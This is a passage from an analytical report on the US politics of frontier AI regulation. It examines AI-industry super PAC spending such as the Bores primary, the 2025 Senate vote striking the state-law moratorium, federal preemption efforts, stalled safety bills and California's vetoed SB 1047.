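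Representative Lori Trahan already faces this choice. She is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws and adds audits of recursive self-improvement, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes. The new text is closer to what advocates want, but Republicans like Erin Houchin would lose the part they valued most. Houchin backed the pair's earlier draft because it would prevent "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

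The two strategies conflict less over investigations. From January, Hawley will be in the minority and will need a Democratic committee chair to keep up the pressure on OpenAI. Democrats will want a Republican partner so that the hearings don't look like an attack on Trump's donors. Hawley and Blumenthal could meet both needs by working together. Turning their findings into law would still require the votes of at least three more Republican senators to end debate, and ten more if Trump vetoed the bill.

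## The 2026 elections as a test of votes against money

A Republican senator deciding whether to defy Trump on AI also has to think about the industry's super PACs. Their money could influence how members behave after the election, by making some grateful for help and others afraid of an attack, though it was never likely to decide which party controlled Congress.

### The purpose of attacking one candidate

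Leading the Future copied its method from the crypto group Fairshake. In 2024, Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York, and all three lost. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, thinks this probably made many other candidates wary of regulating crypto.

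Suppose a legislator is considering whether to sponsor an AI safety bill. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a super PAC will attack her for it, and an attack would lower her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points, so the threat lowers it by 2 points on average. If voters never hear about the bill, sponsoring it gains her nothing, and she will be tempted not to. If the bill is popular enough to add 3 points, she should sponsor it anyway. If allies pay for advertisements in her defence and that halves the damage, her average loss from the threat falls to 1 point. But the super PAC may influence hundreds of legislators by paying for a single attack, because the others fear being next.

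Piper argues that Fairshake's method worked because few voters pay attention to crypto, and that it fails on AI because voters care about AI more and more. She published this the day before Alex Bores lost his primary, so her title looks premature, but her argument doesn't depend on one race.

Super PACs also spend money to help candidates. Michael Beckel of Issue One said in KIOS's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that such spending shapes "who is at the table" when Congress writes laws. By July, Leading the Future had put two-thirds of its spending into supporting candidates, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, which tracks election filings. It spent the other third, $8 million, attacking Bores.

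### The Bores race

New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, reliably elects Democrats, so the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 effectively decided the seat. Bores was a state assembly member and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported his warning that the industry's spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Leading the Future says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. One early advertisement did mention AI, claiming that laws like Bores's would create a "chaotic patchwork".

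Bores won 34.9% of the vote and lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won 38.9%. They were 4,303 votes apart.

The usual figures for the two networks' spending, $8 million against Bores and $15 million for him, come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Other sources support the figure for spending against Bores. Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate had already declared $6.47 million by 8 June, according to Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Three later counts based on election filings also put that spending at about $8 million, but they differ on how much Public First spent. They appear in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which relays CNBC's analysis, in a newsletter by HR NEWS (2026) and in Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

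| Count | Leading the Future, against Bores | Public First, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | $8 million | $15 million |
| UA.News | $8.3 million | About $15 million |
| HR NEWS | $8.2 million | $13.2 million |
| Transformer | Over $8 million | Over $13 million |

The higher figure for Public First is doubtful. In July, Citation Needed showed the network spending $15.6 million on all Democrats combined. Miller and colleagues report that more than $1.6 million went to Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, which leaves at most $14 million for Bores. Citation Needed's line-by-line list, *Recent expenditures*, also contains six identical digital purchases of $294,142 within three days. If five of them are repeat reports of one purchase, counting them separately would overstate the total by about $1.5 million, most of the difference between the estimates. But they could be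 six separate purchases, so a range of $13 million to $15 million is safer.

Other groups, including one funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen and another backed by AI workers, brought the total for Bores to more than $19 million. His AI-linked supporters therefore outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

But Lasher also had a wealthy supporter, the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who put at least $10 million into supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Their combined total was about $18 million, so the two sides were nearly even, and the race is a poor test of whether the bigger spender wins.

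Bores's supporters also spent much of their money late. The industry had already spent $1.1 million attacking him when Public First's Democratic arm entered the race in February with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that this arm had declared only $3.9 million for the race by 9 June. At least 70% of its spending therefore came in the last two weeks.

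The late spending may not have achieved much. A mid-May Emerson College poll had Lasher at 22% and Bores at 20%, with 32% undecided. By the primary, Lasher had gained 17 points and Bores 15. The poll's margin of error was almost 5 points, but there is no sign that the advertising won Bores more of the undecided voters than Lasher got.

Lasher also had the support of the party establishment. He had worked for both the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. In November 2025, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put his chance of winning at 61% and Bores's at 10%. The day before the vote, they put Lasher's at 68% and Bores's at 31%.

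Leading the Future's attacks may have helped Bores. KIOS reports that the many advertisements in the race seemed mainly to make him better known in a crowded field. His supporters' advertisements were among them, so it is hard to tell how much the attacks contributed. Bores, an underdog, came within about four points of the favourite despite the $8 million attack.

The industry did not gain a dependable ally in Lasher either. He supports a national moratorium on data centres, and in his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

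### Why the November win rates mislead

In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%), according to NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when it reported this. These results make the industry's money look more effective.

Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. It spent $1.1 million on Ritchie Torres and $290,000 on Yvette Clarke through Think Big, according to Citation Needed. Both are sitting members of Congress from New York. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that AI super PACs usually back incumbents, who overwhelmingly win.

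To see how much this can matter, suppose the money has no effect and each network's candidates win 95% of safe seats and 40% of close ones.

| Hypothetical network | Safe seats | Close seats | Expected wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports mostly safe candidates | 40 | 8 | 41.2 of 48 | 86% |
| Supports mostly close contests | 6 | 11 | 10.1 of 17 | 59% |

The first network looks far more successful only because it chose easier races. The division into safe and close seats is invented, but it produces win rates close to the real ones. The real win rates are therefore no evidence that either network's money changed anything.

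The national swing to the Democrats also decided many races. In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican affiliate spent nearly $1.6 million during the primaries to help Scott Singer, partly by attacking one of his rivals. Think Big spent $310,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who kept his seat. Several other Republicans backed by Public First's network also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Working with both parties is a sensible way to pass laws, but a network that does so loses some races when one party has a bad year.

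### The closer contests

The industry's worst defeat was in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the final weeks to save the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews. Public First's Brad Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you", but one race is weak evidence for that. Graham was already in trouble when the committees stepped in, so this is another case of money going to the hardest races. Andrews also campaigned on protecting children online and phone-free schools, issues not closely related to frontier AI. The spending failed to save Graham, but there is no good evidence that it hurt her.

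Leading the Future thinks its money works better in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and influence his approach to AI policy. Primary voters also can't use party labels to choose between candidates. In a Republican primary in Montana, Aaron Flint beat Al Olszewski by 30 points after an industry super PAC spent $877,000 on advertisements for Flint. "I got crushed," Olszewski said in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). With a margin that large, Flint might well have won the primary without the advertisements, and he lost the general election in November.

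The victories of Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener matter more for deterrence because both had written state AI laws. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign in Colorado, but Democrats gained three House seats there, including his, so the national swing may explain his victory. Public First's network gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, but his San Francisco district would have elected a Democrat in any case. Neither man seems to have faced an attack like the one on Bores. Their victories show that writing an AI law needn't end a political career, but they don't show that its author can win despite $8 million of hostile advertising.

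Some candidates the industry helped don't share its views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and says AI "could also destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California, who got nearly $600,000 in support, is closer to the group's position and stresses innovation and competitiveness.

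Candidates don't have to promise a super PAC anything in return for its help, and most of the advertisements leave AI out. Public First advertises in the same way. For example, its network promoted the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy by quoting Trump's praise of her. Candidates who win with its help therefore can't cite its advertising as evidence that voters chose them for their views on AI safety.

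### The backlash against AI money

The AI industry's election spending itself became an issue. Common Dreams reports that in a Data for Progress and Guardrails Action poll of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters of likely voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by the super PACs of AI companies or executives. About three in five Republicans agreed. About 85% of likely voters were concerned about AI companies and tech executives spending money on the midterms, while about 72% were concerned about spending by the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC.

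Like Quinnipiac's question about guardrails, this one didn't require voters to weigh the issue against a candidate's party. The result is also awkward for Public First, because Anthropic is an AI company too. Lasher criticised both sides' money in his speech, and a Republican who is attacked for supporting safety rules could do the same.

Voters can hold AI money against the candidates it helps only if they know about it. A spokesman for the left-wing Working Families Party said in The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* that attacks tend to backfire once people learn who paid for them. But names such as Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC reveal little about who funds the groups. In May the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission about Leading the Future's two affiliates, according to Bloomberg Government's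 *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). It alleged that each had sent more than 90% of its spending through two Delaware corporations, which hid the firms that made the advertisements.

The backlash had a clearer effect on donors. Greg Brockman withdrew his second $25 million gift during the staff protests that followed the Bores primary. Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, broke with the group in mid-October and started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. His departure made it harder for the group to present itself as bipartisan, just before Democrats won both chambers.

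Leading the Future still had money to spend when it held back in the autumn. In July it had $31.5 million and promised to keep building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In late October its network reported $34 million in cash. An analysis by The Intercept, relayed by HR NEWS, found that the two rival networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and about $8.5 million on general elections, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races.

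The Intercept attributes this retreat to public anger about AI and data centres. Leading the Future says primaries are a better use of money, which is also plausible, and it may have been saving for 2028. But Public First held back even more despite having public opinion on its side, so fear of voters can't fully explain why both networks did. Public First had spent just $1.1 million on general elections by 26 October, though CNBC counted $6.9 million, probably because it included other groups that favour stricter rules.

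### Whether the attack frightened anyone

In his concession speech, Bores said of his opponents, "They set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" (WYSU, 2026). The threat looks weaker than it did when Leading the Future announced its first target. By late June the group had attacked only one candidate, and he nearly won. Legislators have also seen a rival network spend more to defend him than the industry spent against him. If the legislator in the earlier example now sees a 5% chance of an attack, and expects her allies to halve the damage, her expected loss from the threat is half a point instead of 2.

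She can't rely on those allies, however. Defending Bores took at least a fifth of Public First's midterm spending, and he still lost. The network could afford very few campaigns on that scale, and most state legislators who write AI bills are less well known than Bores. Fairshake's example also offers limited reassurance. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026, but his earlier defeat had kept him out of Congress for two years, and Transformer notes that many people credit Fairshake with electing the most pro-crypto Congress ever.

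Supporters of regulation have started making threats of their own. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June, spent more than $1 million against Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, who both lost, and promises to oppose other candidates backed by the industry. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who works for a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. The new Congress hasn't voted yet, so his prediction is untested.

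Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center predicted the opposite, telling Scripps News that the industry's spending was "absolutely going to pay off" once the new Congress took office. A vote on preemption would help settle the disagreement. The fairest test would compare the winners Leading the Future supported with members of the same party, from similar districts, who got no help, and would allow for what the winners already believed.

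Even that comparison would miss bills that members were too afraid to introduce. The number of members willing to sponsor strict bills, particularly among those who expect a difficult primary, may be a better sign of fear. Members will have to decide whether to sponsor such bills knowing that Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028.

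## Blocking a federal bill compared with passing one

A member of Congress who fears a super PAC can usually avoid trouble by doing nothing, and if enough members do nothing, the law stays as it is. That helps catastrophic-risk advocates when the AI industry asks Congress to override state laws, but hurts them when they want a law of their own.

The bill in the earlier example has a 70% chance of passing each of five veto points, and so about a 17% chance of becoming law. If advocates win the firm support of one committee chair, the bill is certain to pass that stage, but its overall chance rises only to 24%. If they instead persuade the chair to block it, its chance falls to zero. The same phone calls, letters and testimony can therefore achieve far more against a bill than for one, if they reach someone who controls a veto point.

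### The moratorium vote of July 2025

In spring 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill. The Senate can pass some budget bills by simple majority instead of 60 votes, so the moratorium's opponents would need a majority of their own to remove it. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of such bills unless they affect the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal grants. Under his text of 5 June, states that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

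The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this, but it gave opponents a new argument. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that advocacy groups warned states could lose their share of the entire $42 billion broadband programme. Supporters could reply that only the new $500 million was at stake, and Insurance Journal (2025) described the Senate text the same way. Republican senators from states with large rural areas had reason to worry under either reading.

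Opponents of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. These officials were defending their own powers, and a Republican senator could agree with them without seeming to side with Democrats. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors' letter. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that bereaved parents also appealed to lawmakers. One of them, Megan Garcia, said the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Independent artists condemned it too, according to The Trichordist's *Senator Cruz Joins the States on AI Safe Harbor Collapse*. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill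 State AI Regulations for a Decade* lists more than 140 civil society groups, the House Freedom Caucus and the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm among the opponents.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's loudest Republican opponent in the Senate. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. She hoped the deal would also help her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. But Axios (2025) reported that states would have had to show that even the exempted laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

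That night LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, published an analysis suggesting that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday, warning that Tennessee could lose its own AI protections. Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly began calling Blackburn's office. She withdrew from the deal that evening and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025).

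The final vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* quotes a reporter who, just after Blackburn changed her mind, counted only three likely Republican votes against the moratorium. With all 47 Democrats, that made 50, one short of the majority needed to remove it. Once a few more Republicans wavered, the rest had little reason to vote for an unpopular provision that was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to strike it. Only Thom Tillis voted no, and he was reportedly voting against every amendment on principle.

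### What safety groups added

Safety groups probably contributed speed and expertise more than political weight. Axios (2025) reported that Republicans who opposed the moratorium mostly wanted to keep their states' laws and broadband grants. Blackburn's stated concerns, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* lists as children, creators and conservative groups, did not include catastrophic risk.

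The LawAI analysis is the best-documented contribution from people who specialise in advanced AI. It was a well-timed legislative subsidy, because a senator who already disliked the moratorium learned from it within hours that her exemptions might fail. The attorneys general also employed lawyers who could have found the flaw, though perhaps not overnight. Bannon's colleagues claim that his programme persuaded Blackburn. According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, Cruz blamed China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader, among others, but not the Republican governors. When one or two votes separate success from failure, several contributions can each be decisive, so nobody can divide the credit precisely.

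The episode is also a warning, because for about a day Cruz had an agreement that offered exemptions to parents and artists but left laws on frontier AI unprotected. The agreement failed partly because of a badly chosen clause, which a future drafter could replace.

### Preemption after the moratorium

Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws within five months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language in November, which supporters hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. That bill needed 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, which put opponents in a stronger position than in July, and Congress left the language out.

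Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. An executive order doesn't have to get through Congress, but it can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. If he is right, the task force would have to persuade judges to overturn them.

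However, a lawsuit can push a state to change its law before a court rules. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had decided the cases, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but they show how the administration can weaken a state law that Congress has refused to override.

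The White House went back to Congress with a framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

Advocates have to defeat every attempt at preemption, because one success is enough to make it law. Suppose each attempt has a 15% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five succeeds is then about 56%. If one did, advocates would have to clear every veto point themselves to repeal the statute.

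### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt to combine preemption with safety rules came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. When they released their draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, a safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose its three-year freeze on state laws. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court against other state measures (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

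On 23 July the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The commerce secretary's power to suspend a dangerous model would extend to a company's internal use of it. In exchange for the new federal duties, Section 9(b) would have kept states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

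On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turned this clause into floor preemption, so that stricter state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The details matter because a state law might require faster incident reports than the federal law but lighter audits, and somebody would have to decide whether it is "more protective".

Industry groups would prefer one set of rules. The trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue, but the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues more convincingly that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most, though few small businesses train models large enough for the FRONTIER Act to cover.

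Every state law that survives gives companies another reason to want a national standard, so defending state laws successfully gives advocates bargaining power. Floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal ones, uses little of that power, because companies would take on new federal duties and still face stricter state laws. Keith reported that Butler suggested a middle course on a panel about preemption on 1 December, in which Congress could match the strongest state protections and let ordinary legal rules settle direct conflicts. Companies might accept that if the national standard were predictable enough, but advocates would have to be sure that the federal law was as strong as those state protections.

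### How the Senate's safety bills stalled

For a few weeks in September 2026, an AI safety bill seemed likely in the Senate. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. Negotiators planned to include a duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models, but also an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

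That day Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent a bill creating an AI Safety Board with power to set binding standards. The bill would have required frontier developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz objected, which was enough to block the bill.

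An objection blocks only passage by unanimous consent, so Warner could still have sought a committee hearing and a floor vote. But Cruz led the committee responsible for the Commerce Department, where the board would have sat. He said he shared the concerns about safety, but that the bill gave the board too much authority and that a federal standard also had to deal with the "patchwork of state laws". A legislator who stops a popular bill this way while supporting its general aim is harder to criticise than an outright opponent.

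### The White House accord

While Warner was asking for binding rules, Trump was meeting technology executives at the White House. Trump, Elon Musk and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the resulting "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It sets out four layers of checks: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, internal teams that test whether the safeguards work, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the company's board. Asked whether the commitment was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

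The accord gave Speaker Mike Johnson something to cite instead of a bill. Speaking outside the White House, he praised the industry's principles but did not commit to any legislation. The accord could still help advocates later, because it states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Companies that have agreed to outside audits can't easily call them unworkable, though they can still oppose penalties for failing one.

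### What Congress did pass

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no binding law on catastrophic AI risk, but it could still act on AI. On 1 December the House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal approval for data centres and other projects, by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour. The Senate had passed it by 62 to 33 on 20 November, and Trump has signalled that he will sign it, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026).

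The bill passed both chambers in less than three months. Environmental groups and several tribal coalitions opposed it, so organised opposition isn't enough to stop a bill. They could have blocked it in the Senate by keeping the motion to advance it below 60 votes, but the motion got 73. Supporters could promise cheaper energy, senators from both parties had written the bill, and the president supported it. No frontier safety bill had all of these advantages.

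Restrictions on selling AI chips to China were also close to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had let three such measures into the annual defence bill. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed at the same stage. The outcome differed this time partly because Nvidia's position had changed. The defence bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

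### Obstacles in the new Congress

Bills still pending will lapse in January. The table covers the main proposals on frontier AI, most of them described by Crowell & Moring or Roll Call. The last column is a judgement based on the sponsors' parties and the new balance of seats.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Hardest veto point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a safety agency exists | 60 votes in the Senate, since its leading sponsors are all on the left |
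| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Khanna | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist, with criminal penalties | 60 votes in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Require audits and incident reports, and allow emergency orders | 60 votes in the Senate, if floor preemption drives Republicans away |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner, Schatz | Set binding standards and give the government early access to models | Senate floor time, because one senator can block the shortcut |
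| Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Cruz, Klobuchar | Create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | Democratic committee chairs, if it still overrides state laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu | Make companies able to shut systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order it | Rival House committees |
| Risk evaluation bill | Hawley, Blumenthal | Require federal testing before release | The president, since it has support in both parties |

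Committee rivalry matters because Trahan's and Warner's bills give power to the Commerce Department and Lieu's gives it to Homeland Security, so committee chairs have a stake in which approach wins. A single panel on AI could settle the rivalry, but some incoming House chairs have lobbied against one. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that Schumer hasn't said whether he wants one.

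The Senate Commerce Committee, one of the places where a bill can be blocked, should become more favorable to AI safety laws. Cantwell, who helped to strike the moratorium, was the committee's senior Democrat at the time and is a likely successor to Cruz as chair. She has proposed making developers report losses of control and dangerous cyber capabilities. Under her, the committee could refuse to take up a preemption bill. It could also approve a safety bill, but that bill would still need Republican votes to end debate on the Senate floor.

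Trump remains the hardest obstacle to remove. The most awkward bill for him to veto would be one that made the accord's audits and board committees legal duties, since he signed the accord. But that bill would leave out most of what Sanders wants. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December, after Anthropic announced that it was halting development of its most advanced models, and he plans to reintroduce his ban in January (Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026)). On the preemption panel on 1 December, neither Butler nor the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.

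## State bills vetoed, narrowed and signed

While Congress has argued over whether to override state AI laws, a few states have passed the first binding American laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. The first attempt failed in 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required more of frontier developers than the state's present law does.

### What SB 1047 required

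The final text of Senator Scott Wiener's bill, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million, and a great deal of computing power, on further training of such a model. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The term also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing, with little human oversight, what would be a serious crime if a person did it.

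Starting before training, the developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, not copies that others had already downloaded. The developer also could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

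The bill would also have required the company to report safety incidents to the attorney general and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. It would have barred the company from punishing employees who warned the state about dangers. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved later changes to the thresholds.

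Wiener had already amended the bill to meet many of Anthropic's objections, and the company then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to The American Prospect. The amended bill let the attorney general sue only if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, and the developer had ignored its own plan or fallen short of the industry's best practices.

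An early version of the bill passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1. The final votes were closer, at 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding the veto would have required 54 of the Assembly's 80 members and 27 of the Senate's 40. The Senate's final vote was above that threshold and the Assembly's was six short, though California's legislature has not overridden a governor's veto for more than 40 years.

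### The two coalitions

SB 1047 drew on more of the advocates' sources of influence than any earlier frontier safety bill. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the *Los Angeles Times* and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union. SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, and more than 100 film artists signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it. The bill's co-sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. After the veto, they issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

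Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the California bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, who had attended Kinney's birthday party. The startup investor Y Combinator lobbied formally in California for the first time, and also chose someone with close ties to the governor. Both investors said they spoke for small technology companies, but both also had stakes in OpenAI.

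Some scientists also opposed the bill. Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that it would harm open research.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, issued her own statement the next day. Three of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, represented parts of Silicon Valley. The American Prospect calculated that they had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software firms in trade groups that opposed the bill, counting employees' donations. That doesn't show that the money changed their minds, since members from Silicon Valley have many constituents in the industry. Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act suggests that his position has changed considerably since then.

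### Rival polls

Both sides claimed to have the public behind them.

| Poll, 2024 | What respondents heard first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (AIPI), July | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | Only arguments against the bill | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Dean Ball, 13–14 September | Arguments that a supporter and a critic of the bill had agreed on | 62% | 25% |

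The July figures come from AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Of AIPI's two August polls, *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* found 65% support and the later one found 70%. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) sets out in full the Bold Decision poll, which the California Chamber of Commerce promoted. Respondents first read that AI could bring the state up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. The bill would have covered a startup only if it spent at least $10 million on training. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill".

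Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill, helped to write the September questions, which makes that poll the hardest to dismiss. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports majority support among both Republicans and Democrats. As a rough test of endorsements, the survey also listed prominent people and groups on each side, including Hinton and Bengio for the bill and Pelosi against it. With those names listed, 48% of respondents sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents, a narrower lead than the bill had on its arguments alone. The question also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that the scientists' names reduced support, but there is no sign that they increased it.

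Even 28% support after such a hostile description suggests that Californians leaned towards the bill. But these pollsters didn't ask respondents whether they would hold a veto against Newsom. He also couldn't run for governor again, so California's voters had little power to punish him.

### Newsom's reasons

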